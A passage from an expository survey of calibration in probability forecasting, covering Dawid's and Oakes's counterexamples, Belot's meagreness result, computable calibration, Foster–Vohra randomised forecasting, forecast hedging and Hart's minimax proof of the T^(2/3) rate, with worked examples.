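On every day with a 20% forecast, the chance of rain is 70%, whatever happened earlier. Pratt's argument, applied this time to the adversary's probabilities, shows that these days behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the forecaster announces 20% infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days therefore converges to 70%. Likewise, the frequency in any other bin used infinitely often converges to f(x), which is the wrong value for that bin.

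Announcing f(x) instead of x wouldn't help the forecaster, because the adversary would then apply f to the new number. Only a forecast with f(x) = x would help. Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has such a point, but f has none, so it can't be continuous. It jumps at 50%, where the chance of rain drops from 100% to just under 50%.

Oakes's argument has a small gap, because it requires a forecast value that recurs infinitely often. A forecaster who announces 1/2 + 1/(t + 2) on day t never repeats a value. The adversary's chance of rain is then 1/2 − 1/(t + 2), and the difference between the forecast and this chance shrinks to zero. By Dawid's theorem, applied to the adversary's distribution, this forecaster passes every test set with probability one. In a comment printed directly after Oakes's note, Dawid gave a simpler sequence that defeats this forecaster too.

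### Rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%

In Dawid's sequence, the outcome y_t is 1 if the forecast p_t < 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This makes any deterministic forecaster miscalibrated, whether or not the forecaster is coherent. A forecaster is deterministic if the history alone determines its forecasts, with no random draws.

If p_t is below 1/2, it rains, and y_t − p_t is more than 1/2. If p_t is 1/2 or above, it stays dry, and y_t − p_t is −1/2 or less. All rounds in a bin have the same forecast and therefore the same outcome, so their misses have the same sign and can't cancel. A bin with n rounds thus has an absolute gap of at least n/2. Adding up over the bins gives

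calerr(T) ≥ T/2.

The best error bound a forecaster can guarantee without randomisation is exactly T/2. No deterministic forecaster can guarantee less, and announcing 50% every day achieves this bound, since each round then adds at most 1/2 to the error. The score K_T therefore may never fall below one half.

Here are five rounds against the forecaster from the previous section who treats the weather as a coin of unknown bias and announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n.

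| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast p_t | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Outcome y_t | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y_t − p_t | −0.50 | +0.67 | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.50 |

The gaps are −1.5 in the 50% bin, +0.67 in the 33% bin and +0.60 in the 40% bin. The calibration error is 2.77, compared with the lower bound of 2.5. The pattern then continues forever, with every odd day dry after a forecast of exactly 50% and every even day wet after a forecast slightly below 50%.

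Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, points out that the sequence in Dawid's example looks computable, so another forecaster could predict it perfectly, yet the algorithm it was built against is always wrong. An oblivious adversary, one that doesn't react during the game, is enough, because someone who knows a deterministic method can run it in advance and write down all the outcomes before the first round.

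Coarser bins don't help the forecaster either. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) states the example with two bins, one for forecasts below 50% and one for the rest. Misses are all positive in the lower bin and all negative in the upper bin, so the two absolute gaps still add up to at least T/2.

None of this contradicts Dawid's theorem. Given the earlier outcomes, a coherent forecaster assigns each outcome in the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so their probability for the first T outcomes together is at most 2^(−T), which goes to zero as T grows. (For the five rounds in the table it is 1/60.) The forecaster therefore gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero, although it can still occur.

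### How many sequences defeat a forecaster

In a second comment on Oakes's note, Mark Schervish proved that every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences. He was answering a possible objection that Dawid's sequence is a rare exception, since the weather doesn't depend on the forecasts. Belot (2013) recounts and extends Schervish's results in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*.

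A small change to Dawid's rule makes this plausible. The adversary follows the rule except on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it chooses the weather freely. Only 20 of the first million days are free, too few to correct the averages, so the forecaster fails on every one of the uncountably many sequences these choices can produce.

Schervish also proved that for uncountably many sequences, no computable forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is computable if a computer program could calculate its forecasts. Schervish concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid answered that these sequences are still sparse in an intuitive sense, because every computable coherent forecaster assigns the set of them probability zero.

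Belot challenged this answer with a notion of size that doesn't use probabilities. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if any finite weather record can be extended by finitely many days so that no further continuation lies in the set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and topologists call a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Belot proved that, for any deterministic forecaster, the sequences on which they are calibrated form a meagre set, so miscalibration is typical. This holds even if calibration means only that the average miss goes to zero separately for forecasts below 50% and for the rest.

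The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence, and the second wants the opposite. If the second player has a winning strategy, the calibrated set is meagre. The second player wins by following Dawid's rule until the average miss in one of the two bins is at least 25 points in the wrong direction, then ending the turn. A turn six times as long as the record so far is always enough. Since this happens on each of the second player's turns, at least one of the two averages does not converge to zero, whatever the first player does.

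There are only countably many computable forecasters, and a union of countably many meagre sets is meagre, so all of them fail on a typical sequence.

"Typical" is meant here in a topological sense, and typical sequences need not be likely. A typical sequence contains infinitely many dry spells that are each ten times as long as the entire record before them, and a fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence. With probability one, the coin produces a sequence on which the forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, even though the set of those sequences is meagre. Belot's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect real forecasters to fail on real weather.

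It does weaken Dawid's reply to Schervish, in which he measured the bad sequences by the forecasters' own probabilities, although the dispute was about whether those probabilities deserve trust. Belot criticizes the view that rationality requires coherent probabilities updated by conditioning. On that view, a rational person must be certain of succeeding at a task while knowing that success is topologically rare among all the possibilities. He sees no special problem for a pragmatic statistician who uses coherent methods without claiming that rationality requires them.

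### Testing on every computable selection

Even if no forecaster passes on every sequence, Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, defined what it means to pass on the sequence that actually occurs, using a much stricter test than plain calibration.

The forecaster has to pass the 1982 test for every selection rule that a computer program could carry out, a requirement Dawid called computable calibration. There are only countably many programs, so a coherent forecaster is still certain of passing all these tests together.

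Some such restriction is necessary because, for any sequence of weather, some rule happens to select exactly the rainy days. The rule could be a fixed list of dates, which doesn't formally depend on any outcome. The frequency of rain on those days is 100%, so a forecaster who regularly announced 30% on them would fail. Before 1985, the natural safeguard was to make the tester name the rule in advance. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, Vovk calls computability a valid replacement when the sequence is infinite.

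*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) traces the idea to the work of Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church on random sequences in the 1930s. Von Mises required heads to have the same long-run frequency in every subsequence a gambler could select from a series of coin tosses. Dawid's test reduces to that requirement when the forecaster always announces 50%, but it also applies when the probability changes every day.

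### Two forecasters who both pass

Dawid proved that if two computable forecasters both pass the test on the same sequence, the difference between their forecasts goes to zero, so they differ by more than, say, one percentage point on only finitely many days.

To see why, suppose that forecaster A's probability of rain exceeds forecaster B's by more than a percentage point on infinitely many days. A program can calculate both forecasts, so a tester can select the days on which A's is higher by about a point or more. On these days A's average forecast stays above B's by at least a fixed amount. The frequency of rain can't approach both averages, so at least one forecaster fails. In the persistent weather of the previous section, for example, someone who knows the pattern gives a higher probability of rain than the coin forecaster on days that follow rain, and the coin forecaster fails on those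 days.

Dawid proposed treating the agreed values as the objective probabilities for that sequence. This gives "the probability of rain on Tuesday" a meaning without assuming repeated trials of the same Tuesday. He called the agreement Jeffreys's law, after the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had written that predictions from a well-tested law become reliable whether or not the law is true.

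In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) describes some odd features of these objective probabilities. They depend on the information available. Someone who sees only past rainfall may correctly arrive at 30%, while someone with radar may correctly arrive at 90% on some of the same days and 5% on others. With enough information, the probabilities could all be 0% or 100%, so they are compatible with a deterministic world. They don't exist for some sequences, because Schervish's result implies that no computable forecaster passes the tests on those sequences.

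Even where objective probabilities exist, no program can find them in every case. Suppose one could, and let Dawid's rule determine each day's weather from its forecast. The resulting sequence is computable, so a second program can forecast 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one, and pass Dawid's computable tests. The objective probabilities are therefore 100% and 0%, but the first program's forecasts are off by at least 50 points every day.

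The test also has weaknesses. Like the 1982 test, it requires an infinite record, and selecting days misses some patterns. In 1939 Jean Ville showed how to construct, for any countable list of selection rules, a sequence that passes them all for a fair coin, yet whose running share of heads never drops below one half. *Prequential Randomness*, by Vovk and Shen, works out a stronger test that is based on Ville's idea and that Dawid had only sketched. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at the forecaster's odds without going into debt. The forecaster fails if some computable betting strategy makes the gambler's fortune grow without limit.

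Betting also gives a version of Jeffreys's law that does not require computability. In Vovk (2023), *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the entire future, and a sceptic bets against each of them with separate play money. The sceptic has a strategy guaranteeing that either the two sets of forecasts converge or the winnings from at least one forecaster become infinite.

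Suppose A forecasts an 80% chance of rain the next day and B forecasts 50%. The sceptic bets against each forecaster with separate capital. The bet against A multiplies the first capital by 5/6 if it rains and by 5/3 if it doesn't, which A considers fair because 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 5/3 = 1. The bet against B multiplies the second capital by 4/3 if it rains and by 2/3 if it doesn't, which B considers fair. The product of the two capitals then grows by a factor of 10/9 whether or not it rains. After 100 such days it has grown by a factor of about 37,600, so at least one of the capitals has grown at least 194-fold. The forecaster it was bet against had given such growth a probability of at most 1 in 194. Persistent disagreement over one-day forecasts can therefore discredit a forecaster within months, although the sceptic can't choose which one.

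### Ways round the counterexample

Dawid's adversary has to know which side of 50% the forecast will fall on, and a forecaster can hide this by choosing the forecast at random. Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, but the grid of possible forecasts must keep getting finer. V'yugin showed that if the random forecasts are limited to whole percentage points, an adversary can keep pushing the average error on one side of 50% back up to at least a quarter of a percentage point.

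The other way around the problem is to make the test continuous in the forecast, so that 49.9% and 50% count as nearly the same. The coin forecaster in the table then passes, because the wet days just below 50% offset the dry days at 50%. Deterministic forecasters can pass such tests on every sequence.

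## Foster and Vohra's forecaster that is calibrated on every sequence

Dean Foster, a statistician, and Rakesh Vohra, an economist, proved that a forecaster who draws forecasts at random can stay calibrated whatever the weather does, without knowing anything about it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, set the problem up as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. Oakes and Dawid had shown that Nature wins this game if the forecaster may not randomise.

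### What the theorem guarantees

In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra state the theorem as follows. There is a randomised forecaster such that, for every ε > 0 and every sequence of outcomes,

lim Pr(K < ε) > 1 − ε as T → ∞,

where K is the squared calibration score after T rounds. Since this holds for every ε, however small, the limit is in fact 1. The ordinary score K_T goes to zero in the same sense, because K_T² ≤ K.

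The probability in this statement comes entirely from the forecaster's random draws, whereas in Dawid's theorem it was the forecaster's opinion about the weather. Foster and Vohra assign no probabilities to the weather, so their forecaster needs only a reliable source of random numbers.

The guarantee holds even against an adaptive adversary, who knows the forecaster's method and the full history but not the current draw.

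The time the forecaster needs to become calibrated doesn't depend on the weather either. Carvajal (2009) proves this in *Statistical Calibration* for a version where each bin stands for a small interval of probabilities, and the error counts only how far the frequency of rain lies outside that interval. For every ε there is a date, the same for all sequences, after which this error stays below ε forever with probability at least 1 − ε.

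V'yugin showed that a forecaster with a fixed list of permitted forecasts can't bring the score to zero on every sequence. The usual remedy is to start with a coarse list, use it until the score is about as low as that list allows, and then restart with a finer one. If each stage is long enough, the errors from earlier stages become negligible.

Foster and Vohra wrote up the theorem as a University of Chicago technical report in 1991, and *Biometrika* published it in June 1998. By then, other researchers had found shorter proofs. Sergiu Hart devised one of them from the minimax theorem in 1995 and wrote it up formally in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022). Foster (1999) added another in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, though he wrote that the literature probably didn't need it. His algorithm is almost identical to the first one he and Vohra found in 1991,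 but he wrote that the original proof that it worked was very long.

### Why the draw has to stay hidden

Dawid's adversary defeats a deterministic forecaster by giving all the misses in a bin the same sign, so that its gap can only grow.

Suppose instead that the forecaster chooses at random between two neighbouring bins, one where it has rained more often than forecast and one where it has rained less often. Rain today would widen the gap between forecast and observed frequency if the forecaster draws the first bin, and narrow it if the forecaster draws the second. A dry day would do the reverse. The adversary must choose the weather before learning which bin was drawn, so neither choice is sure to widen the gap.

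Foster and Vohra quote Schervish's remark, in his 1985 comment on Oakes, that Nature has a harder time making many forecasters look bad at once than making one look bad. A randomised forecaster in effect chooses at random among many deterministic ones, and the adversary has to defeat most of them with the same sequence of outcomes.

A forecaster that randomises must choose each forecast with a probability that depends on past forecasts and outcomes. One that tosses a coin every day to decide between 49% and 51% is badly calibrated if it always rains, because it rains on 100% of the days given each forecast.

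### Hedging between neighbouring forecasts

Foster and Hart found a simple way to do this, which they call forecast hedging. The permitted forecasts are 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, and the forecaster tracks a gap G(p) for each forecast p. The gap is positive if it rained more often than p on the days the forecast was p, and zero if the forecaster has never used p.

If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the gap at 0% must be positive, because a forecast of 0% can only be wrong when it rains. Similarly, the gap at 100% must be negative, because a forecast of 100% can only be wrong when it stays dry. The gap must therefore change from positive to negative between two neighbouring forecasts. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

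Say the gap is +2 at 30% and −1 at 40%. The forecaster then announces 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. To see what this achieves, consider the sum of the squared gaps over all bins,

S = Σ_p G(p)².

Announcing p changes only the gap of that bin, from G(p) to G(p) + y_t − p, so S changes by

2G(p)(y_t − p) + (y_t − p)².

The second term is at most 1. The danger lies in the cross term G(p)(y_t − p), which can be as large as the gap itself. In the example, its expected value if it rains is

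1/3 × 2 × 0.7 + 2/3 × (−1) × 0.6 = 0.067,

and if it stays dry it is

1/3 × 2 × (−0.3) + 2/3 × (−1) × (−0.4) = 0.067.

The adversary's choice never makes a difference. If the lower forecast has gap g and the upper one has gap −h, the expected cross term is gh/((g + h)N), which does not depend on y_t. This small remainder exists because the two forecasts are 10 points apart, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer.

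If the adversary could see the draw, they would make it rain after 30% and keep it dry after 40%. The expected cross term would then be 1/3 × 1.4 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.73, eleven times as large, and a finer grid would not eliminate it.

The average forecast in the example is 36.7%, where a straight line from the gap of +2 at 30% to the gap of −1 at 40% crosses zero. Oakes's adversary worked by making the gap jump past zero. A forecaster that randomises between two neighbouring points can behave on average as if it announced a point where the gap is zero, even though no such point exists on the grid.

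The method works especially well when it rains every day. Suppose N = 10 and the forecaster chooses the lowest forecast with a gap of zero whenever there is one. The forecaster announces 0%, then 10%, then 20%, and so on, and each forecast is off by less than the last. On the eleventh day, they announce 100%. The gap at 100% remains zero, so they announce 100% every day from then on, and the calibration error stays at 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 5.5.

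### How fast the squared gaps grow

If the expected cross term were zero in every round, the expected value of S would grow by at most 1 per round and would be at most T after T rounds. For comparison, a forecaster who always announces 50% while it always rains has S = T²/4.

The remainder from the grid adds something to this. Since gh/(g + h) is at most (g + h)/4, and g + h is at most √(2S), the expected growth of S in one round is at most

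1 + √(S/2)/N.

Adding this up over the rounds gives

√(E(S)) ≤ √T + 0.36 T/N.

To get back to the calibration error, we use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of N + 1 absolute gaps is at most √((N + 1)S). Dividing by T then bounds the expected score K_T by

√((N + 1)/T) + 0.36 √(N + 1)/N.

The first term goes to zero as the record gets longer. The second remains and is of order 1/√N, the order Foster and Hart give for this version. With forecasts in whole percentage points (N = 100), the second term is about 3.6 points.

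The long-run error becomes much smaller if the forecaster replaces the gap in each bin with the average miss, which is the gap divided by the number of days in that bin. Suppose the gap of +2 at 30% built up over 10 days and the gap of −1 at 40% over 20 days. The average misses are +0.2 and −0.05, so the forecaster now announces 30% with probability 1/5 and 40% with probability 4/5.

The proof for this version tracks a different total, X, which adds up the number of rounds times the squared average miss over all bins. X/T is the squared calibration score K. If a bin has had n rounds with average miss e, one more round with miss x = y_t − p changes X by

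2ex − e² + (e − x)²/(n + 1).

The term −e² is what the first version lacked, and it appears because a new round dilutes the old average. Hedging makes the expected value of 2ex equal to the expected value of |e|/N, whatever the weather. Since |e|/N − e² is never more than 1/(4N²), the first two terms together add at most 1/(4N²) per round in expectation. The last term is at most 1/(n + 1), so within one bin it adds up to no more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only like the logarithm of T. Therefore

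E(K) ≤ 1/(4N²) + (N + 1)(1 + ln T)/T.

In the long run, the expected K_T is at most 1/(2N), or half a percentage point when N = 100. No forecaster restricted to the same grid can guarantee less. If it rains each day with probability 1/(2N), independently of other days, the true chance lies halfway between the two lowest forecasts, 0 and 1/N, so every permitted forecast is off by at least 1/(2N).

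### Foster's proof by approachability

Foster's 1999 proof uses almost the same forecaster but derives the result from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about games with several payoffs. In each round of such a game, a player receives a list of numbers. The player wants the average of these lists to approach a target set, and the opponent wants to prevent this.

Blackwell gave a condition under which the player can bring the average payoff to a convex target. For any average outside the target, the plane through the target's nearest point, at right angles to the line joining the two, separates the average from the target. The condition is that the player always has a random choice whose expected payoff falls on this plane or on the target's side of it, whatever the opponent does. Playing such a choice each time brings the average to the target.

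Foster divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and permits only their midpoints as forecasts. With m = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The days that receive the same forecast form a bin, which is acceptable if the frequency of rain in it lies within its interval. A bin's excess is its number of rainy days minus the most that the top of the interval allows. Its deficit is the fewest rainy days that the bottom of the interval allows minus the actual number. These excesses and deficits, divided by T, are the payoffs in Blackwell's game, and the target is the set of payoff lists with no positive entries.

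The forecaster announces the midpoint of any bin that is in good order. If there is none, the lowest bin must have an excess and the highest a deficit, so somewhere a bin with an excess lies directly below a bin with a deficit. The forecaster randomises between these two, again in inverse proportion to the size of the problem. (The published rule named the wrong pair of neighbours, a slip that Carvajal corrected.)

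Suppose the bin from 20% to 30% has an excess of 2 and the bin from 30% to 40% has a deficit of 1. The forecaster announces 25% with probability 1/3 and 35% with probability 2/3. Both problems are measured from the same border at 30%, so a rainy day adds 0.7 to the excess if it falls in the lower bin, and takes 0.7 off the deficit if it falls in the upper one. The expected cross term is

1/3 × 2 × 0.7 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.

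On a dry day, 0.3 replaces 0.7 and the signs reverse, so the result is again zero. This satisfies Blackwell's condition without the remainder of 0.067 that the first hedging rule left.

Foster stops at the conclusion that the score goes to 1/(2m) or less, but the same calculation also gives a rate. With no cross term, the sum of the squared excesses and deficits grows by at most 1 per round in expectation, so it is at most T after T rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excesses and deficits of the m bins then add up to at most √(mT). The calibration error also includes the distance from the border of each interval to its midpoint. That is 1/(2m) per round, or T/(2m) in total. So

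E(calerr(T)) ≤ √(mT) + T/(2m).

The first term, √(mT), is also roughly the error that chance alone causes for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In this respect, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather does about as well against an adversary as one who knows the probabilities does when outcomes are random. The second term comes from rounding. After a million rounds with 10 intervals, the terms are about 3,200 and 50,000, so rounding causes nearly all of the error. With 100 intervals, they are 10,000 and 5,000. The best number of intervals depends on the number of rounds.

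Foster thought his algorithm had two advantages over the earlier ones. The proof is short, and the forecaster randomises only between two adjacent values. A user who hears "25%" when the forecast could have been "35%" may not care much about the difference, and would care even less with a finer grid. But the adversary has to know which of the two values will be drawn to keep the forecaster miscalibrated in the long run.

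### Fudenberg and Levine's game in each round

The economists Fudenberg and Levine gave a proof in *An Easier Way to Calibrate* (1999; first version 1995) that also works for more than two outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather. They found Foster and Vohra's original construction, which relied on a series of approximations, somewhat complicated and wanted to replace it.

Their forecaster first makes each permitted forecast K times (K here is the number of repetitions, not the squared score). It then treats each round as a separate game. The loss in this game is the expected increase in a total like X above, the sum over bins of the number of rounds times the squared distance between forecast and frequency. The forecaster plays the strategy that minimizes the worst-case increase in that round and does not look further ahead, which is why Fudenberg and Levine call the method myopic.

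To show that the increase is always small, they imagine that the adversary has to reveal the probabilities of today's outcomes first. The forecaster could then announce the closest permitted forecast, and the total would grow by at most

1/(K + 1) + λ²

in expectation, where λ is the greatest distance from any probability to the nearest permitted forecast. The first term covers bins with few rounds, in which one more outcome can move the frequency a lot. The initial repetitions keep it small. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can guarantee the same bound without the adversary revealing anything, as long as the forecaster may randomise. The average of the total per round therefore ends up no higher than this bound, and a large K with a fine grid makes it as small as one likes.

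The proof shows that a good strategy exists in every round but, as Fudenberg and Levine say, it does not specify the strategy. The forecaster has to compute it each day by solving a small linear programme. Forecast hedging is easier for rain or no rain because it needs only a table of gaps and simple arithmetic. With several outcomes, there is no simple place where the gap changes sign, so the forecaster needs something like Fudenberg and Levine's daily game.

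### Correcting the record without predicting

The hedging forecaster uses only the number of days and the number of rainy days in each bin. Shuffling the past days while keeping each forecast with its outcome would not change the distribution of the next forecast. So the forecaster cannot detect that wet and dry days are alternating, even if they do so for a year.

Foster and Hart conclude that "forecasting" is a misnomer for such procedures and suggest "backcasting". The procedures ensure that the past record will hardly get worse, whatever happens tomorrow, but they do not predict tomorrow's outcome. Foster and Hart add that no method could predict the weather without some assumption about how the adversary behaves. Carvajal similarly says that Foster and Vohra's algorithm adjusts to compensate for its past errors but gets no information about the future from the past, which may contain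 none.

Forecast hedging is a systematic form of the cheating that Dawid described in 1982. He expected cheating to bring only some improvement, but hedging removes almost all of the calibration error. A forecaster who is sure it will rain tomorrow but cares only about calibration may still have to announce a 30% or 40% chance of rain because of what happened last month.

The remark about backcasting applies more to these particular procedures than to guaranteed calibration in general. Suppose the forecaster keeps one table for odd days and another for even days, and hedges separately in each. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, the forecaster will announce 0% on even days from the start and 100% on odd days after a few weeks. The guarantee against every sequence still holds for each table. Fudenberg and Levine report that calibration extends to conditional forecasts of this kind,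 as long as the number of conditions doesn't grow too quickly with time. But the forecaster has to think of separating odd and even days, because the hedging rule includes no step for finding such patterns.

Foster and Hart also think that forecast hedging may help explain why good calibration is so common among forecasters of yes-or-no events, such as FiveThirtyEight. They do not claim that these forecasters hedge on purpose, only that good calibration should not surprise us when it is so easy to achieve. They suggest checking whether such forecasters' current errors tend to offset their past ones. FiveThirtyEight's calibration curve fits equally well with a more ordinary explanation, that its models of elections and sport are reasonably good.

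## Hart's minimax proof and the T^(2/3) rate

A hedging forecaster stays calibrated by offsetting past errors, and proving that this works requires tracking the gaps between forecasts and outcomes from day to day. Sergiu Hart, a game theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, found a proof that avoids this tracking. He starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy, for whom calibration is easy. The minimax theorem then shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the strategy can do equally well. The proof also shows that this forecaster can keep the expected calibration error to order T^(2/3).

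Hart gave the argument at a lecture in 1995, and Foster and Vohra printed it as a section of their 1998 paper. In a 1999 paper, Foster still cited it as a personal communication. He also thanked Hart for the proof of that paper's only result, so the approachability argument in the previous section is partly due to Hart. Hart finished a first version of his own account in August 2018 and published it in 2025, in a volume marking the centenary of the mathematician David Gale. Foster and Vohra stated their 1998 results only for T going to infinity, but Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, point out that Hart's argument directly gives the bound O(T^(2/3)).

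### Von Neumann's theorem

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 is about games in which two players choose at the same time and one player's loss is the other's gain. Each player has a finite list of strategies and may also use a mixed strategy, which means drawing a strategy from the list at random with chosen probabilities. Foster and Hart put the theorem in an if-then form, which reads as follows for losses:

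If, for each mixed strategy of the opponent, you have a reply that keeps your expected loss at or below v, then you have a single mixed strategy that keeps it at or below v whatever the opponent does.

You hear the opponent's strategy before choosing your own in the "if" part, but not in the "then" part. In these games, you can guarantee an equally good result without hearing it, though not knowing the opponent's strategy would normally be a disadvantage.

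Suppose you and an opponent each show heads or tails, and you lose 1 if the coins differ. If you know that the opponent shows heads with probability 70%, you show heads and lose 30% of the time. Whenever you know the opponent's probabilities, you can show the likelier side and lose at most half the time. By the minimax theorem, some mixed strategy loses at most half the time against every opponent, and tossing a fair coin is such a strategy.

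The conclusion fails if the players can't randomize. If you knew your opponent's choice, you could match it and never lose, but without knowing it you could lose with either heads or tails.

The minimax theorem can also fail if the players have infinitely many strategies. Suppose each player names a whole number, and you lose 1 unless yours is larger. If you know the opponent's probabilities for each number, you can name one so large that you lose less than 1% of the time. But whatever mixed strategy you choose, the opponent can name a number so large that you lose more than 99% of the time, so you can't guarantee an expected loss below 0.99.

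### Making the forecasting game finite

To make the game finite, we fix the number of rounds T and allow only N forecasts, the midpoints of N equal intervals, as in Foster's proof. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score K_T after the last round.

A strategy in this game specifies a move after every possible history. Foster and Vohra count the forecaster's strategies that depend only on past outcomes. The forecaster could face 2^T − 1 different histories over T rounds, and a strategy assigns one of N forecasts to each, so there are N^(2^T − 1) strategies. With ten permitted forecasts, there are ten million strategies for three rounds and 10^1023 for ten rounds. If the players can also react to past forecasts, there are more strategies, but still finitely many.

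A forecaster using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan at random before the first day, whereas the forecasters in earlier sections drew each forecast on the day. The two methods are equivalent for a player who remembers the full history, so the minimax theorem applies to those forecasters too.

### Calibration against a known adversary

Suppose the adversary must reveal a mixed strategy before the game, but not the plan drawn from it. On day t, the forecaster can use the strategy and the history so far to calculate q_t, the probability of rain. The forecaster then announces p_t, the permitted forecast closest to q_t.

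For example, the adversary might toss a coin once and make it rain every day if it lands heads and never if it lands tails. On the first day q_t is 50%, which is halfway between the permitted forecasts 45% and 55% when N = 10, so the forecaster announces 45%, say. The forecaster learns from that day's weather how the coin landed, so from then on q_t is either 100% or 0%, and the forecaster announces 95% or 5% every day.

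In general, each day's miss has a part due to chance and a part due to rounding:

y_t − p_t = (y_t − q_t) + (q_t − p_t).

Rounding adds at most half the width of an interval, or 1/(2N), per round, and so at most T/(2N) to the calibration error over T rounds. In the example with the single coin toss, nearly all of the error comes from rounding, which adds 0.05 a day after the first day, or about 50 over 1,000 days.

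For the chance part, take the bin of days with forecast p, and let M(p) be the sum of y_t − q_t over those days. The history determines q_t and therefore whether day t belongs to the bin. Given that history, y_t − q_t has expected value zero, so, as in Dawid's proof, only the squares remain when we take the mean of M(p)². Each day in the bin contributes a variance of q_t(1 − q_t), which is at most 1/4. If the expected number of days in the bin is n(p), then

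E(M(p)²) ≤ n(p)/4.

The mean size of a random quantity is at most the square root of its mean square, so E|M(p)| ≤ ½√n(p).

It remains to add up the N bins. Their expected sizes n(p) sum to T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their square roots is at most √(NT), which it reaches when all bins are equally large. Chance therefore adds at most ½√(NT) to the expected calibration error, and together with rounding this gives

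E(calerr(T)) ≤ T/(2N) + ½√(NT).

Dividing by T gives

E(K_T) ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T).

If T is at least N³, then √(N/T) is at most 1/N, and the expected score is at most 1/(2N) + 1/(2N) = 1/N.

If the adversary reveals its mixed strategy, the forecaster can keep the expected score to at most 1/N, whatever that strategy is. By the minimax theorem, some randomised forecaster therefore achieves the same bound against every adversary without being told the strategy. Hart's paper thus shows that N³ rounds are enough for an expected score of 1/N.

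Most of this proof is a version of Dawid's theorem for a finite number of days. Apart from rounding, the forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy is a coherent forecaster whose distribution P is the true one. P comes from the adversary's strategy, so Dawid's worry that P might be wrong does not arise.

The reply to a known adversary is also deterministic, since the history determines q_t. The guarantee against an unknown adversary requires randomized forecasts, because Dawid's sequence gives every deterministic forecaster a score of at least one half.

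In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra outline the same proof for the squared score K. They use the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1 and require k to be much smaller than the cube root of T, so T must again be large relative to k³. They bound the expected squared score by 1/k, but their calculation actually gives 1/k², because the bins' shares of the rounds add up to 1. This agrees with Hart's result, since a squared score of 1/k² means K_T is at most 1/k.

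### Choosing the grid

A finer grid of permitted forecasts reduces rounding error but spreads the days over more bins, so each bin has fewer days over which random error can average out. The bounds for 1,000 rounds, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Forecasts N | Rounding | Chance | Bound on expected K_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
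| 16 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 16.3 |

A grid of whole percentage points is therefore too fine for a record of 1,000 days. Over a million days, it gives an error of 1 percentage point, half from rounding and half from chance.

Rounding and chance contribute equally when N is the cube root of T. Each then adds ½T^(2/3) to the calibration error, so

E(calerr(T)) ≤ T^(2/3).

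If the cube root of T isn't a whole number, rounding it changes only the constant in the bound. The bound is smallest when N is the cube root of 4T, which is about 16 for 1,000 rounds, but this lowers it only to about 0.94 T^(2/3).

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the rounding error, T/N, against the chance error, √(NT). If N grew more slowly than the cube root of T, the rounding error would grow faster than T^(2/3), and if N grew faster than the cube root, the chance error would grow faster than T^(2/3).

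The forecaster needs 1,000 rounds to guarantee an expected score of 10%, which is less than three years of daily forecasts. A guarantee of 1% needs a million rounds, or more than 2,700 years. A website that forecasts thousands of sports matches a year would reach both totals sooner, but the 1% guarantee would still require a thousand times as many forecasts as the 10% guarantee.

These numbers are slightly higher than necessary, because the variance q_t(1 − q_t) is close to 1/4 only when the chance of rain is near 50%. In the bin from 0% to 10%, it is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The limits for the next four bins are 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25, and the upper five bins mirror these. The ten limits add up to 1.9, compared with 2.5 when each bin's limit is 1/4. The chance part of the expected score is therefore at most √(1.9/T), which falls to 5 points after 760 rounds, enough for a score of 10%.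 The same calculation with 100 bins gives about 677,000 rounds for a score of 1%. The reduction approaches one third as N grows, so the number of rounds still grows like N³.

The guarantee bounds the expected score, and an unlucky series of draws can produce a worse one. But a quantity that is never negative exceeds ten times its mean with probability at most 1/10. After a million rounds, the expected score is at most 1%, so the chance of a score above 10% is at most 1/10. Foster and Vohra use this kind of step to turn a bound on the expected score into a statement about probability.

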